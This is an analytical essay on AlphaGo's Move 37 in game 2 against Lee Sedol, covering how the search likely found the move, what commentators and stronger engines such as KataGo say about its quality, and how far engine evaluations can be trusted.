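*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) quotes Fan Hui's written commentary, which describes the AlphaGo data he looked at at DeepMind after the match. According to Fan, a few moves before Move 37, AlphaGo was not considering it and predicted a different move. Its data also indicated that a human would hardly consider the move, a shoulder hit. AlphaGo found Move 37 only when Lee played move 36, and then, in Fan's words, "boldly decided that this move would work even better."

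This is the most informative thing anyone has reported about how AlphaGo chose the move, though it is a little ambiguous. The "different move" could be another point for Black's 37th stone or another move by Lee at 36. Both may be true, because an expected continuation contains moves by both sides.

AlphaGo's search would often find a move with a low prior late, so the late discovery doesn't imply a flash of inspiration. P10 was only a point in an open area until Lee played Q11, which made it a shoulder hit. Before then, AlphaGo could examine P10 as a reply to Q11 only in simulations that included Q11. In the worked example, a move with this prior needs nearly 20,000 simulations through the position before it gets its first visit. If AlphaGo had mainly been searching other moves for Lee, relatively few simulations would have gone through Q11.

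Once Lee played Q11, AlphaGo kept the part of its search tree below that move, discarded the rest and started every new simulation from the actual position. P10 could then quickly get its first visit and accumulate more. Fan Hui used the word "boldly" for something that would appear in the record as one move's visit count overtaking another's.

The finding is also evidence against a plan running from move 15 to move 37, which Kierulf's account might suggest. If AlphaGo was not considering P10 a few moves beforehand, it did not play the earlier stones to prepare for it. The stones may still have worked well together, and AlphaGo may have valued the ones at the bottom for their general usefulness in the centre. P10 would then help explain how well the earlier stones turned out, but not AlphaGo's reasons for playing them.

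Lanctot and his colleagues were looking for a plan, and the closest thing to one in the program is the sequence of most visited moves. By Fan Hui's account, that sequence did not include move 37 shortly before AlphaGo played it.

His report describes the data only in words, which is a weakness. He doesn't say how many moves "a few" is, which move AlphaGo had been expecting, or how far ahead Move 37 was in the end. He had the data and no obvious reason to misdescribe it, and his account fits the way the algorithm works, but nobody outside DeepMind can check it.

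### How much of the record is public

DeepMind had already published a full record of one move, from an informal game against Fan Hui. Silver and colleagues printed six diagrams of the position, showing the value network's estimate for each possible move, the search values using only the value network, the search values using only the playouts, the priors, the share of simulations that went to each move, and the most likely continuation according to the search. Fan Hui answered with a different move from the one AlphaGo predicted, but in his comments after the game he preferred the predicted move.

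The diagram of priors leaves out anything below 0.1 per cent. Move 37's prior was one in ten thousand, or 0.01 per cent, so P10 would have been blank if DeepMind had drawn the same diagram for that move.

Much less information is public about Move 37. Google gave the rounded prior, and Fan Hui said that the search had favoured another move until shortly beforehand. Neither gave P10's visit count, its value or the sequence that AlphaGo expected to follow it. DeepMind published more about the program's preferences in places, but as commentary. In his notes on game 5 in DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, Fan Hui says that AlphaGo would have played differently from Lee at move 17. This tells a player what to look at, but not how strong the preference was.

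The missing numbers would answer some of the questions the commentators left open. Visit counts and values for P10 and P7 would show whether AlphaGo searched Redmond's more normal move, and whether it rated P10 much better or only slightly better. The two sets of values would show whether the value network and the playouts gave similar results.

The expected continuation might be the most useful part of the record, because it bears on the objection that White could have taken territory with Q10. If AlphaGo's main line had White playing Q10 and Black still doing well, a player could follow the sequence to see how Black would respond. If the main line had White playing P11, as in the game, a player could look next at the value AlphaGo gave Q10. In both cases, a record of how AlphaGo chose move 37 would also be evidence about how good the move was, because other people could play out the moves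 on a board and judge them.

### Would AlphaGo have played it again?

In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (January 2017), Kat Bailey asked whether a second AlphaGo, had DeepMind trained one from scratch, would have played the same move, and whether the same AlphaGo would have played it again from the same position. The record might also have settled these questions.

Bailey's answer to the first question is clearly no, because training involves many random choices and the self-play games might never have explored moves of this kind. Nothing guaranteed the move, but the value network didn't need to have been trained on it to judge the position that followed, because the network is designed to generalise from its training positions to others.

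DeepMind's training method also made odd positions common. To produce each training example, the program played a game up to a random point, made one move completely at random, and then let the self-trained policy finish the game. The value network learned from the position right after the random move, so the published network had seen about 30 million positions that followed a move chosen without regard for human convention. A little evidence also comes from outside DeepMind. KataGo, which other people trained separately, would make one exchange first and then play the same point as move 37, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019).

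A user in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* reports that a developer, interviewed during the broadcast of game 2, said AlphaGo would stay the same throughout the match, so there was a fixed program to rerun. Bailey thinks move 37 "could easily not have been chosen", partly because the program might never have sampled such an unlikely move during its search.

AlphaGo takes the move with the highest score at each step down the tree, whereas this argument mistakenly assumes that it draws moves at random from the priors. The bonus of an untried move keeps growing until the program tries it, so whether P10 gets a visit depends mainly on the number of simulations. Bailey also infers that the move must have had a very high value to overcome its prior, but in the example above an advantage of half a percentage point was enough.

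Bailey also infers that the high value must have come from the value network, because the playout policy learned from human games. That is plausible, but the playouts could also have favored Black. They begin after the stone is on P10, so Black could win most of them even if the policy would almost never choose P10 itself.

The search was still partly random. The playouts choose their moves by chance, each network evaluation uses a random orientation of the board, and dozens of threads update the tree simultaneously, in an order that varies between runs. Late in a search, most of this randomness averages out. After 100,000 visits to a move, chance in the playouts would typically shift its value by about 0.002, too little to reverse even the 0.01 difference in the example.

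Luck can matter much more early on. Suppose the value network scores the position after P10 at 0.10, compared with 0.05 for the rival. The first visit averages this score with the result of a single playout, which counts as 1 or −1. If Black wins the playout, the move's value starts at 0.55, and the program returns to it at once. If Black loses, it starts at −0.45, and with the rival as before, the program would not return to the move for about four million simulations. One unlucky playout could delay the discovery of a good move by seconds, or on slower hardware by longer than AlphaGo spent on the whole move.

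Whether AlphaGo would have played P10 again in a rerun depends on numbers that DeepMind has not released. If the search had time to recover from an unlucky start and P10 finished well ahead, AlphaGo would almost always have played it again. If P10 was only just ahead of P7, or AlphaGo found it only near the end of its 81 seconds, it might have chosen a different move in a rerun. DeepMind could have tested this by running the search a hundred times from the position after move 36.

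The result would affect what there is to explain. If AlphaGo chose P10 in 98 of 100 runs, something stable in the position and the networks was responsible. If it chose P10 in 55 and P7 in 45, chance would be part of the reason it played P10 rather than P7, and any commentator who gave a strategic reason for the difference would be attributing some of that chance to strategy.

### What a complete record would leave out

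If DeepMind released everything, the record might show P10 with a value of 0.12 against 0.09 for P7, most of the visits, and a main line that continued with P11 and O10 as in the game. It would then show that AlphaGo chose P10 because it got the most visits, and that it got the most visits because the positions that followed it had better values. It would not explain why those positions had better values, which is what a Go player would want to know.

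Half of each evaluation comes from playouts, which can be examined in more detail. Each playout is a complete game, so an engineer who had saved enough of them could check which areas Black tended to win. But the playouts are crude, and the other half of the evaluation is probably stronger.

The other half comes from the value network, which turns the whole board into a single number. Its inputs include the colour of each stone, how recently the players placed it, how many liberties its group has and whether certain simple captures work. None of them measures territory or influence. If the network uses anything like these concepts, it learned them during training, somewhere in more than a dozen layers of calculation, and the search record contains only the final output. A value of 0.12 isn't broken down into separate amounts for the centre, the stones along the bottom and the weakness of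 White's stones above.

In the film about the match, a DeepMind engineer calls AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean basically agrees, because it combines fairly standard methods. That description fits the rules of the search, which take a page or two to set out, but not what the networks learned. In a later summary of AlphaGo's innovations, DeepMind described the program's greatest strength as its perspective on the whole game, not any one move or sequence. If that is right, the most important part of the explanation for Move 37 is in the networks, which are the hardest part of the program to interpret.

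The record alone can't confirm or refute a professional's account, because the same visit counts and values would fit whether or not the advantage the professional describes raised the network's estimate.

The published version of AlphaGo's value network learned to predict who would win when the self-trained policy played both sides. A high value therefore means that players of that kind tend to win from the position, not that it is objectively good or that a person could win from it. During the game, Fan Hui wondered whether move 37 might be bad for a human but right for AlphaGo, a distinction that quite accurately reflects what the value network estimates.

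## The fuller commentaries written later

On 12 September 2016, six months after the match, DeepMind published detailed commentaries on all five games and on three games AlphaGo had played against itself shortly before the match. Fan Hui prepared them with two stronger players, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, both 9 dan. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, notes that the commentaries include AlphaGo's assessments of some positions. The three professionals could therefore study Move 37 for months, with access to the program's data.

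That makes the commentary better informed than anything from March, but less independent. The analysts knew who had won and often knew which move AlphaGo preferred before they wrote down a reason for it. Baker and Fan quote Zhou calling the program "Professor Alpha". *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* reports a rumour that Gu laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves during the game. If he did, and if the move was Move 37, he later helped to analyse a game he had misjudged. The byline on the game 5 commentary in DeepMind's series lists Fan Hui as the author, Gu and Zhou as expert analysts, and three translators, including Lucas Baker, who had struggled to explain Move 37 to his colleagues in London.

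So the commentary is weak evidence that the move was good, since everyone involved already had reasons to think so. Its arguments are more useful, because other players can check them on a board. The commentators, and others since, have argued that the stone had a particular effect on the board, that it served a plan, or that it decided the game.

### What Fan Hui thought the stone did

Plaat quotes Fan Hui's remarks on Move 37 at length. Fan writes that the move "casts an invisible net across the board" and that, together with Black's stones on the lower side, it creates potential all across the centre. He accepts that it helps White make territory on the right and that Black should be reluctant to give away fourth-line territory, but says "one must give to get." He argues that White was already strong on the right, so an invasion by Black would not have been worth much anyway.

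"Potential" here means an area that neither side has surrounded, but where Black would have the advantage in a fight and might surround points later. When AlphaGo played P10, Black already had stones at K4, N4, P4 and Q5 along the bottom. A block of thirty empty points, spanning columns K to P and rows 5 to 9, lay between those stones and the tenth line. White could still enter the block, but would then have black stones below it and another at its upper right corner.

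Fan's remark about invasion is the first real answer to the objection that White could simply take the territory with Q10. If White had done so and kept pushing down the fourth line as far as Q7, with Black extending alongside each time, White's four new stones would have enclosed twelve points between them and the edge. Black would have had a wall from P10 down to P6, diagonally next to the stone at Q5, and the lower centre would have been closed on two sides.

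If Fan is right, White would have got many of the twelve points without any help. If White could expect eight of them anyway, to use an invented figure, Black would be giving up only four. The argument therefore depends on how much Black could have gained by contesting the right side, which strong players can investigate by playing out invasions. The argument also helps to explain the difference between P10 and P7, the move Redmond had thought more normal. P7 prepared a push into White's side at R8, so it makes most sense if the right side was still worth fighting over, whereas P10 makes most sense if it wasn't.

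The net is harder to check because Fan doesn't put a number on Black's potential or list the moves that P10 made possible. But he does say where the potential was and which stones contributed to it, which most later accounts don't. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* says the stone connected distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups at once and prepared future attacks. It doesn't identify the groups or the attacks, so even a reader with the full game record wouldn't know where to look for them.

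Fan also includes a note that he says he wrote when he saw the move. He begins, "This goes beyond my understanding," then writes that there is nothing wrong with the move globally and that it is going in the right direction. He adds that AlphaGo always pays attention to coordinating its stones, and that a human would never dare to play there because the result is too hard to estimate.

Fan chose to publish this note after the match, but it is the closest thing to a record of what he thought before he knew the result. It supports the story that he quickly sensed something right about the move, although it contains neither the net nor the argument about invasion. He probably saw only a general direction in the first seconds and worked those out afterwards, with Gu and Zhou or with AlphaGo's data. They are the explanation people now quote, and the
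 delay doesn't make them any less correct about why the move was good.

### What the next moves gave each side

Lee had gone out to smoke before AlphaGo played Move 37, Fan writes, which agrees with the film. When Lee came back, he stared blankly at the board, smiled, sat down and began to think. After his reply and two more moves, the right side looked like this, with the asterisk on Q10, which was still empty:

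```
      M N O P Q R S T
 16   . . B . B . . .
 15   . . . . . B . .
 14   . . . . W W . .
 13   . . . . . . . .
 12   . W . . . . . .
 11   . . . W W . . .
 10   . . B B * . . .
  9   . . . . . . . .
  8   . . . . . . . .
  7   . . . . . . . .
  6   . . . . . W . .
  5   . . . . B W . .
  4   . B . B . W . .
  3   . . B W W . . .
```

Lee's move 38, at P11, pushed towards the centre and left the territory at Q10 for later. AlphaGo's move 39, at O10, stopped White from turning around the end of the black stone. Lee's move 40, at N12, jumped ahead of Black's row, so Black could not easily shut in the white stones.

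Black now had two connected stones above the lower centre, and White had a way out into the upper centre. White had not yet taken the fourth-line territory that, in Fan's commentary, Black gives up by playing the move. Black did not have the whole centre either, because the stone at N12 blocked anything Black might have built above the tenth line. "All across the center" is therefore too broad a description of the position three moves later, and "the lower centre" is more accurate.

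AlphaGo also had the next turn, and used it to start play in the lower left. Both players had added two stones on the right, and AlphaGo was free to choose where the next fight would be. Redmond made a similar but more general point in the American Go E-Journal the day after the game. He said Lee had taken territory early and let AlphaGo "dance around the board" with the initiative, which was not typical of Lee.

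The clearest later use of the stone came at move 63, when AlphaGo played Q10. The new stone touched P10, which connected it to P10 and O10, so White could not cut it off. It also stopped White from coming down the fourth line from Q11. Without P10, a black stone at Q10 would have had White directly above it, White's corner stones below, and no other black stone nearby.

Move 63, at Q10, limited White's area from outside, which is usually safer than invading, or trying to live inside it. The move therefore doesn't contradict Fan's view that Black had little to gain from an invasion. But Lee had left Q10 empty and AlphaGo took the point itself, so "give to get" describes the variation in which White takes the territory better than it describes the game.

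Kierulf outlines what followed. With moves 64 and 70, Lee made his group invulnerable to prepare for a fight at the top, while AlphaGo built up its framework, a loosely outlined area that might become territory. The group was probably the white stones running out from the right side, since move 64 came immediately after Q10. If so, those two moves would be a further small gain for Black, because turns used to make a group safe can't be used to make points. When Lee threatened the territory at the top with move 166, AlphaGo gave way there and secured points in the centre.

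If the ten points of territory that Kierulf counted for Black were in the lower centre, Black kept about a third of the thirty empty points in the block below P10. That is reasonable for an area White could enter, but less than the image of a net across the whole board might suggest.

### The fight in the lower left

In March 2020, four years after the match, Redmond and Garlock published the first volume of *AlphaGo to Zero*, an electronic book about it. According to the American Go E-Journal (2020), the book puts Redmond's original comments next to new ones, which lets readers separate what he saw at the time from what he came to think later. The Journal also announced the pair's review of game 2, which they broadcast live on 17 May and the American Go Association later released as a video.

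The most detailed summary of Redmond's argument in that review is a comment by a viewer called decidrophob under the video, *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020). It concerns the lower left, where play had moved after N12. Lee cut Black's stones there by playing E5. The viewer writes that Lee's first regret in the discussion after the game was not playing F4 instead. The moves after E5 made White's stones at the bottom safe and left a black group around D5 cut off from its neighbours.

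Takao Shinji, a leading Japanese professional, was commenting on the Go Premium Channel at the time. According to one viewer, Takao thought the result clearly favoured White and struggled to see what AlphaGo was trying to achieve. The viewer had felt the same. Black seemed to have gained almost nothing in exchange for a heavy group, one too large to give up and awkward to look after.

Redmond explained the position by what the viewer calls "the squeeze from the center". White's stones were safe, but Black could press on them from the centre and limit their value. On this reading, the black stones around D5 were thickness, the players' word for a solid position that exerts influence, rather than a burden. The viewer found this the most convincing verbal explanation of why the position was good for Black, and thought people, including Lee, had found it hard to see the cut-off group that way.

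Takao and Redmond apparently agreed that White had the bottom and Black had stones facing the centre. They disagreed on how much those stones were worth, which was also the question about P10 on the other side of the board. If Takao undervalued the D5 group for the same reason that most professionals would have undervalued P10, that would suggest humans generally misjudge the centre. If he was right, AlphaGo won despite that fight, and the later commentators rate a bad exchange too highly.

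As the viewer reports their opinions, Takao and Redmond were judging the fight in the lower left, not the shoulder hit, so neither opinion is direct evidence about Move 37. P10 and O10 might have made Black's strength in the lower left more useful, since white stones that Black drove into the centre would eventually run into them. But D5 and P10 are eleven columns apart, so the effect would have been indirect.

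A stone can affect a fight this far away through a ladder, where one player chases a stone diagonally across the board in a zigzag. A single stone in the ladder's path can decide who wins the chase. F6 was one of the weak points in Black's position in the lower left. A ladder from there towards the upper right would cross column P at about the fifteenth row, five lines above P10, so P10 would not help in that way. If P10 helped, it was probably through its general influence on the centre. Players could test this by comparing the fight with and without the four stones from P10 to N12.

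The evidence on Redmond and Takao is second-hand and comes from one person, although it is specific enough for others to follow on a board. Takao gave his opinion in 2016 without the help of a strong program. By the time Redmond reviewed the game, AI Sensei had already published KataGo's analysis of it. Redmond may have reached his view without that analysis, but his agreement with modern programs can't count as fully independent support for his view or theirs.

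### Was there a plan?

In his note, Fan wrote that Move 37 was perhaps a sign of AlphaGo's confidence. As an account of how AlphaGo chose the move, this doesn't fit the published method. AlphaGo played the move that its search had visited most often, and nothing in that procedure made it bolder when it was ahead. A strong human player might well need confidence to play P10, and Fan seems to have described what the move would have required of him.

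He also relates the move to an old Chinese saying that a beginner plays the corners, an average player the sides, and a master controls the centre. He says modern professionals do nearly the opposite, because competition and their similar strength have pushed most of them towards the corners and sides, whereas AlphaGo's control of the centre is unmatched. This explains rather well why professionals did not expect the move. If they rarely practised such exchanges, they would have found it hard to judge one.

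A preference for the centre is a weaker explanation of why AlphaGo chose P10. Baker and Fan describe two of its other games, one that fits this preference and one that doesn't. In the first, Black had little secure territory and White held three corners, but AlphaGo made an exchange that strengthened White to increase Black's potential across the board, which resembles Move 37. In the second, AlphaGo played six stones in a row along the second line, from S8 to S13. This gained it four points of territory and gave White strength and influence, but AlphaGo rated keeping White's stones separated as more important.

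Someone who knew only that AlphaGo liked the centre would have predicted the first exchange but been badly wrong about the second. Baker and Fan conclude, more carefully, that the value of influence depends entirely on context. If so, the explanation has to come from the stones on this particular board, and the saying about masters explains little.

Kierulf's account refers to particular stones. AlphaGo's data are evidence against reading his account as a description of a plan, but the shoulder hit could still have justified the early threat at move 15.

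Another viewer of Redmond's review offered a competing explanation of move 15 that doesn't depend on P10. The viewer suggested that the threat was worth making because Black had not yet extended along the bottom. After the extension, Black's group would be strong enough by itself that the threat would add little, and would not make up for the chances it gave away on the right. The viewer thought older players may have disliked the threat because they had only considered it together with the extension.

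This suggestion comes from an anonymous amateur and could easily be wrong. If it is right, move 15 was already sensible when AlphaGo played it, and the later shoulder hit only happened to suit it. A player can compare the two accounts by replacing move 37 with P7. Move 15 should then look like a loss if Kierulf is right, or much the same if the viewer is right.

### Did the stone decide the game?

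Silver makes the strongest claim for the move, saying in the 2020 interview that *AI Finds A Way* reprints that it turned out to be brilliant and made a "beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game". Plaat writes that the move changed the course of the game, and Hassabis had said in 2019 that its role was decisive. Fan describes the stone in far more detail than any of them, but in the commentary Plaat quotes, he does not say that it won the game.

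Part of Silver's claim has decent support. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reported that Lee had been outclassed in some of the middle-game play in the centre. Kierulf described AlphaGo securing points there with move 166, and the squeeze Redmond described also worked from the centre. So the centre probably mattered a good deal. But Black's position there eventually included many stones, and Silver doesn't say which part of the pattern depended on P10. The same sources would support a similar claim about several of AlphaGo's other moves.

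Other people who followed the game closely located the turning point, or the most telling moment, somewhere else:

| Person | What seemed important | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Redmond | A few slack moves by Lee, after a balanced middle game | American Go E-Journal |
| Yoo Changhyuk | Lee's mistakes during byo-yomi | Google |
| Myungwan Kim | AlphaGo's move at D14, on the left side | Viewers of *AlphaGo to Zero* |
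| Lee Sedol | His own choice of E5 over F4 | A viewer of *AlphaGo to Zero* |

Kim was as impressed by D14 as others were by P10, though D14 never became famous. Two viewers remember his comment slightly differently. One recalls him saying that if D14 was a good move, the program was stronger than he was. The other recalls him saying that if AlphaGo knew the move worked, it knew the entire board and Lee had no chance. A KataGo analysis in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) shows the sharpest rise in Black's winning chances at a third point, move 50.

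These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because "decided the game" can mean different things. The British Go Association put the final score at only a few points in Black's favour. In such a close game, any good move or mistake worth more than the margin can be called decisive. There may have been a dozen of each in the game's 211 moves. Move 37 could be one of them without being more important than the rest.

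Silver may be making the stronger claim that Lee was lost after Move 37 whatever he did. Redmond's judgement that Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game is evidence against this. Lee's reported regret about E5 is also evidence against it, at least if F4 would have given him a playable game.

A more modest claim is that AlphaGo would have lost if it had played an ordinary move at 37. None of the commentators tried to show this, and they couldn't have shown it from the game record, which contains only what happened after P10. A fair test would have equally strong players finish the game many times from the position after move 36, with Black playing P10 in half the games and P7 in the other half. If Black won about as often with P7, Fan could still be right about what the stone at P10 did, but that stone would not be why Lee lost.

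## What stronger Go programs say about the move

Nobody has published a set of repeated games from the position after move 36. The nearest substitute is to analyse the position with a program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, such as KataGo, which is free to download. KataGo's main developer, David Wu, has reported that it rates P10 as a good move, but as one of several that were about equally good.

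### How to read a program's evaluation

Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search, but it learned only from games against itself, not from human games (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). After a week of training on several dozen graphics processors, it was probably as strong as a good professional or slightly stronger. Training has continued, and KataGo is now very probably far stronger than the program that beat Lee.

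In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes KataGo's training as a loop. KataGo plays against itself using search, which makes it stronger than the network alone, and the network then learns to predict the moves KataGo made with search.

Someone who loads an old game into KataGo can see each move's prior, the win rate and expected score in points after a search, and how the candidate moves rank. Another program, AutoGo, has a teaching mode that displays the figures from before and after the search separately, so users can see which moves looked better or worse once the program had examined them.

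The win rate before a move is already based on the player choosing well, as long as the search has found the right move. A good move therefore leaves the win rate roughly where it was, while a mistake lowers it. If the win rate rises sharply for the player who has just moved, the program's search had probably missed something.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that KataGo estimates Black's chance of winning at 50 per cent both before move 37 and after P10. If Black's best alternative also leads to 50 per cent, P10 gained nothing over it. If the best alternative leads to 35 per cent, P10 was the only good move, and any other would have lowered Black's chances by at least 15 percentage points. A graph of Black's winning chances would be flat at move 37 in both cases, so judging the move's importance requires comparing P10 with the alternatives.

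Win rates also depend on how reliably a program converts a lead into a win. A user in the forum thread *How is your positional judgement?* estimated that a mistake of about one point in an even position changes the win rate given by ELF, a self-taught program from Facebook, by ten percentage points. In one position, ELF gave Black a win rate of 96.5 per cent, while KataGo gave Black 68 per cent and a lead of 7.8 points. Both programs had Black ahead, so most of that gap may come from how a lead translates into a win rate in each program rather than from different evaluations of the position.

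### Wu's report

Wu described KataGo's evaluation of Move 37 in a comment on *What was so great about Move 37*, the LessWrong discussion that Caleb Biddulph opened at about the same time as his companion post, *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding* (29 May 2025). Wu had commented by that September, so his assessment rests on networks about nine years newer than AlphaGo's.

He reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25 per cent, and that the evaluation of the position changes little at Move 37 or over the two or three moves around it. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had alternatives that were about equally good, so P10 was "not a unique good/best move". Another commenter, DAL, who is not an expert player, had already written that stronger programs rate the move as very good but not optimal, and that KataGo scores Lee's move 38 as the best answer.

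The analysis that AI Sensei published on 9 December 2019 fits these reports. In it, KataGo makes one exchange before playing P10, so P10 was not quite its first choice at move 37. This would explain why DAL called the move very good but not optimal. AI Sensei's introduction doesn't name the exchange, so it is hard to tell whether AlphaGo lost anything by leaving it out.

Wu's report is also evidence against the oldest objection to the move, that White could simply have taken the territory on the right with Q10. KataGo's evaluation after P10 accounts for White's best reply. If Q10 had punished the shoulder hit, Black's win rate would have dropped as soon as AlphaGo played P10, and Wu saw no such drop. This suggests that Fan Hui was right about the exchange as a whole, and that Black could give White the right side without hurting its chances. It doesn't show whether he was also right that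 Black had little to gain from an invasion there.

Wu says White had several good options, so Q10 may not have been a mistake. He doesn't list Black's alternatives, so he doesn't confirm that P7, the move Redmond considered more normal, was as good as P10.

The prior is the only figure Wu gives. Nobody seems to have published a win rate and expected score for P10 and its rivals along with the network, rules and number of simulations used. Lee's move 78 in game 4 has been analyzed more carefully. *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero*, a post on the Online Go Server forum, gives the network, the starting position and links to the full logs. Leela Zero, an open-source program that learned by self-play, never considered Lee's move in millions of simulations, and readers can repeat that result exactly. They can also check Wu's claims, since KataGo is free, but if they got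 a different answer, they couldn't tell whether the cause was an error by Wu, the network or the settings.

Still, Wu has spent years looking at KataGo's analyses of games, and he had little obvious reason to play down a famous success of a program like his own.

### One in ten thousand and one in four

KataGo's prior for P10 is about 2,500 times the figure that DeepMind announced. The two numbers are predictions of different things, so they don't show that AlphaGo badly underestimated the move.

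| | One in ten thousand | About 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Program | AlphaGo, 2016 | KataGo, a recent network in 2025 |
| Training games | Strong amateurs on an internet server | Games against itself |
| What the network predicts | The move a human would play | The move a search would favour |

AlphaGo's and KataGo's figures could both be accurate. If so, people almost never played such a move in 2016, although a strong program rates it as likely to be among the best before examining any variations. The gap between the figures measures how far human habit differed from good play in this position, not how many points the move gained.

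The comparison also suggests that AlphaGo needed a long search to reach P10 largely because its priors came from human games, not because the move required a long calculation. In the earlier worked example, a move with a prior of 0.0001 got its first visit only after nearly 20,000 simulations. With a prior of 0.25 and the same rival, AlphaGo's formula would give the move the second simulation if the rival got the first.

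Wu makes a similar point about the position. He thinks that no critical tactics depend on the move and that the plausible variations and the shapes they produce are obvious. In his view, choosing the move requires judging that those shapes will be good to have 50 or 100 moves later, which he thinks no person or program could work out by brute force. This part of his comment is his own reading as a mid-level amateur dan player, not KataGo output, though a player of that level can see whether a position contains an urgent fight.

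KataGo's analysis is evidence that the move was good, but it does not show how AlphaGo chose it. KataGo's network rated P10 as plausible before any search, whereas AlphaGo's policy network did not, and the two programs may have valued the resulting positions for different reasons. The best evidence of how AlphaGo chose the move is still Fan Hui's description of AlphaGo's data.

#### What a prior leaves out

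A prior of 25 per cent is high, but it doesn't measure the move's quality. In the forum thread *Interesting top policy move* (August 2020), Wu, posting as lightvector, gives an example in which KataGo's network put 43 per cent on a surprising move and 16 per cent on the next one. He warns that the exact percentages vary with the board's orientation, as they did with AlphaGo, so the 25 per cent for Move 37 is also approximate.

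Another user in the thread, Uberdude, tried similar moves in old professional games. In one game from 1976, KataGo gave such a move a prior of only 0.3 per cent, yet after a search its win rate was just one percentage point below that of the best move. In another position, a different move overtook the one with the highest prior, 23 per cent, after a few simulations. A move's prior therefore doesn't settle whether it is good. The case for P10 rests on the evaluation after the search, which Wu and AI Sensei both report as favourable. Its prior mainly shows that the move isn't unusual by KataGo's standards.

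#### A model of human players

KataGo has a separate, specially trained network that could be used to test DeepMind's figure directly. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the July 2024 Human SL network was trained on a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks. Users can also set it to predict professional games from a particular year.

Nobody seems to have published the network's output for the position after move 36. Running it would be easy and would help show whether top professionals of 2015 were more or less likely to play P10 than the amateurs behind AlphaGo's figure, which nobody knows. If the network gave one in ten thousand for the amateurs and one in a hundred for the professionals, the claim that no human would have played the move would look exaggerated. A tiny probability for both groups would support the claim with evidence from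 a second, differently trained network.

The result would need careful interpretation because the network's raw probabilities do not exactly match human habits. Hsueh and Ikeda, in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, made its play more human-like by adjusting the probabilities according to each move's distance from the previous one. That adjustment could matter for P10, which is diagonally next to Lee's stone at Q11. The most useful comparison would be between settings of the same network on the same position, because errors of this kind should partly cancel out.

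### Did the move change the course of the game?

Silver said the pattern that began with Move 37 won the game, and Hassabis called the move's role decisive. Both claims are too strong if Wu is right that the move did not decide the game. On Wu's account, AlphaGo could have played something else and kept about the same chances, and Lee's reply did not lose the game. *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* reports that Myungwan Kim had found almost no mistakes by Lee at around move 150, which agrees with Wu's view.

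The KataGo graph in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* supports the same conclusion, since Black's chances rise most sharply at move 50. Lee played that move, so the rise more likely reflects a mistake by him than a brilliant move by AlphaGo. Move 50 may have mattered more to the result than Move 37 did.

A flat evaluation doesn't show that P10 was unimportant, because the best move in any position leaves the evaluation flat. The existence of equally good alternatives matters more than the graph. It counts against the claim that P10 won the game, but not against the claim that P10 was a strong move, which KataGo's analysis supports.

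The stronger programs' evaluations don't make the move less instructive either. Suppose professionals in 2016 would have said that P10 was three points worse for Black than P7, and KataGo rates the two as equal. AlphaGo would have gained nothing by choosing P10, but the professionals would have been wrong by three points about a whole type of exchange. Wu says that programs commonly suggest moves that are very slightly better on average and that professionals might not consider. Move 37 seems to have been one of these, or perhaps only as good as the alternatives. He thinks later surprises from Go programs have had a much bigger effect on professional play, but that the move isn't a terrible example of a program finding what people had ruled out.

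KataGo's evaluation also doesn't account for how hard the move was for Lee to answer. In normal use, KataGo estimates what happens when both sides play like KataGo, so it can rate a move as even when a human opponent would find it much harder to answer. KataGo has a special mode that takes this into account. In an interview in *Go Lives* (Lantz, 2026), the American Go teacher Nate Morse explains that this mode came from games in which one copy of KataGo could run more simulations than the other. The copy with more simulations learned to choose aggressive moves that its opponent couldn't work out.

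AlphaGo had no such mode against Lee, but P10 may have had a similar effect by accident, since it used up a quarter of an hour of his time. This is the most defensible version of the claim that the move helped AlphaGo win. KataGo's standard analysis can't confirm or refute it, because the claim depends on Lee's remaining time and state of mind as well as the position on the board.

### How far to trust the engines

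Programs such as KataGo, which Go players call engines, give estimates, and nobody knows the truth about a position on a full-sized board. Wu told Go Magic that even on a 7 by 7 board, KataGo's analysis is a very good guess and not a proof. On 9 by 9, the standard networks kept changing their evaluations and finding refutations of their own play, and he spent months training a network specially for that size. He points out that a win rate of 70 per cent reflects uncertainty, because the result would be certain with perfect play.

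Researchers can measure how far a program falls short of perfect play only where the exact answer is known. The thesis *Analyzing KataGo* tests KataGo on endgame positions with known solutions, where it succeeded in 90.8 per cent of its matches against an exact solver. A related paper, *Analysing KataGo* (2024), describes an earlier study of the board game Awari, in which two leading programs that people had thought almost perfect played a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases. Move 37 can't be checked this way because most of the board was still empty.

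The rules can also affect how moves compare. KataGo Books, a collection of KataGo's analyses of small boards, describes a line on the 7 by 7 board in which White's new play is clearly better under Japanese rules, which score more finely, but only equal under others. AlphaGo and Lee played under Chinese rules. A one-point difference would matter little if P10 were five points better than the alternatives, but when several moves are about equal, a change of rules, network or search length could easily reorder them. KataGo's choice in 2019 to play an exchange before P10 is therefore weaker evidence than its choice of P10 itself.

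Engines can also be confidently wrong. They often misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. In a game published on the research site *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91 per cent at move 248 and lost a large group at move 273. According to Wu, nearly every other program tested has the same weakness. Agreement between engines therefore isn't always independent confirmation. AlphaGo and KataGo both learned to evaluate positions from self-play, so they could in principle make the same mistake about P10.

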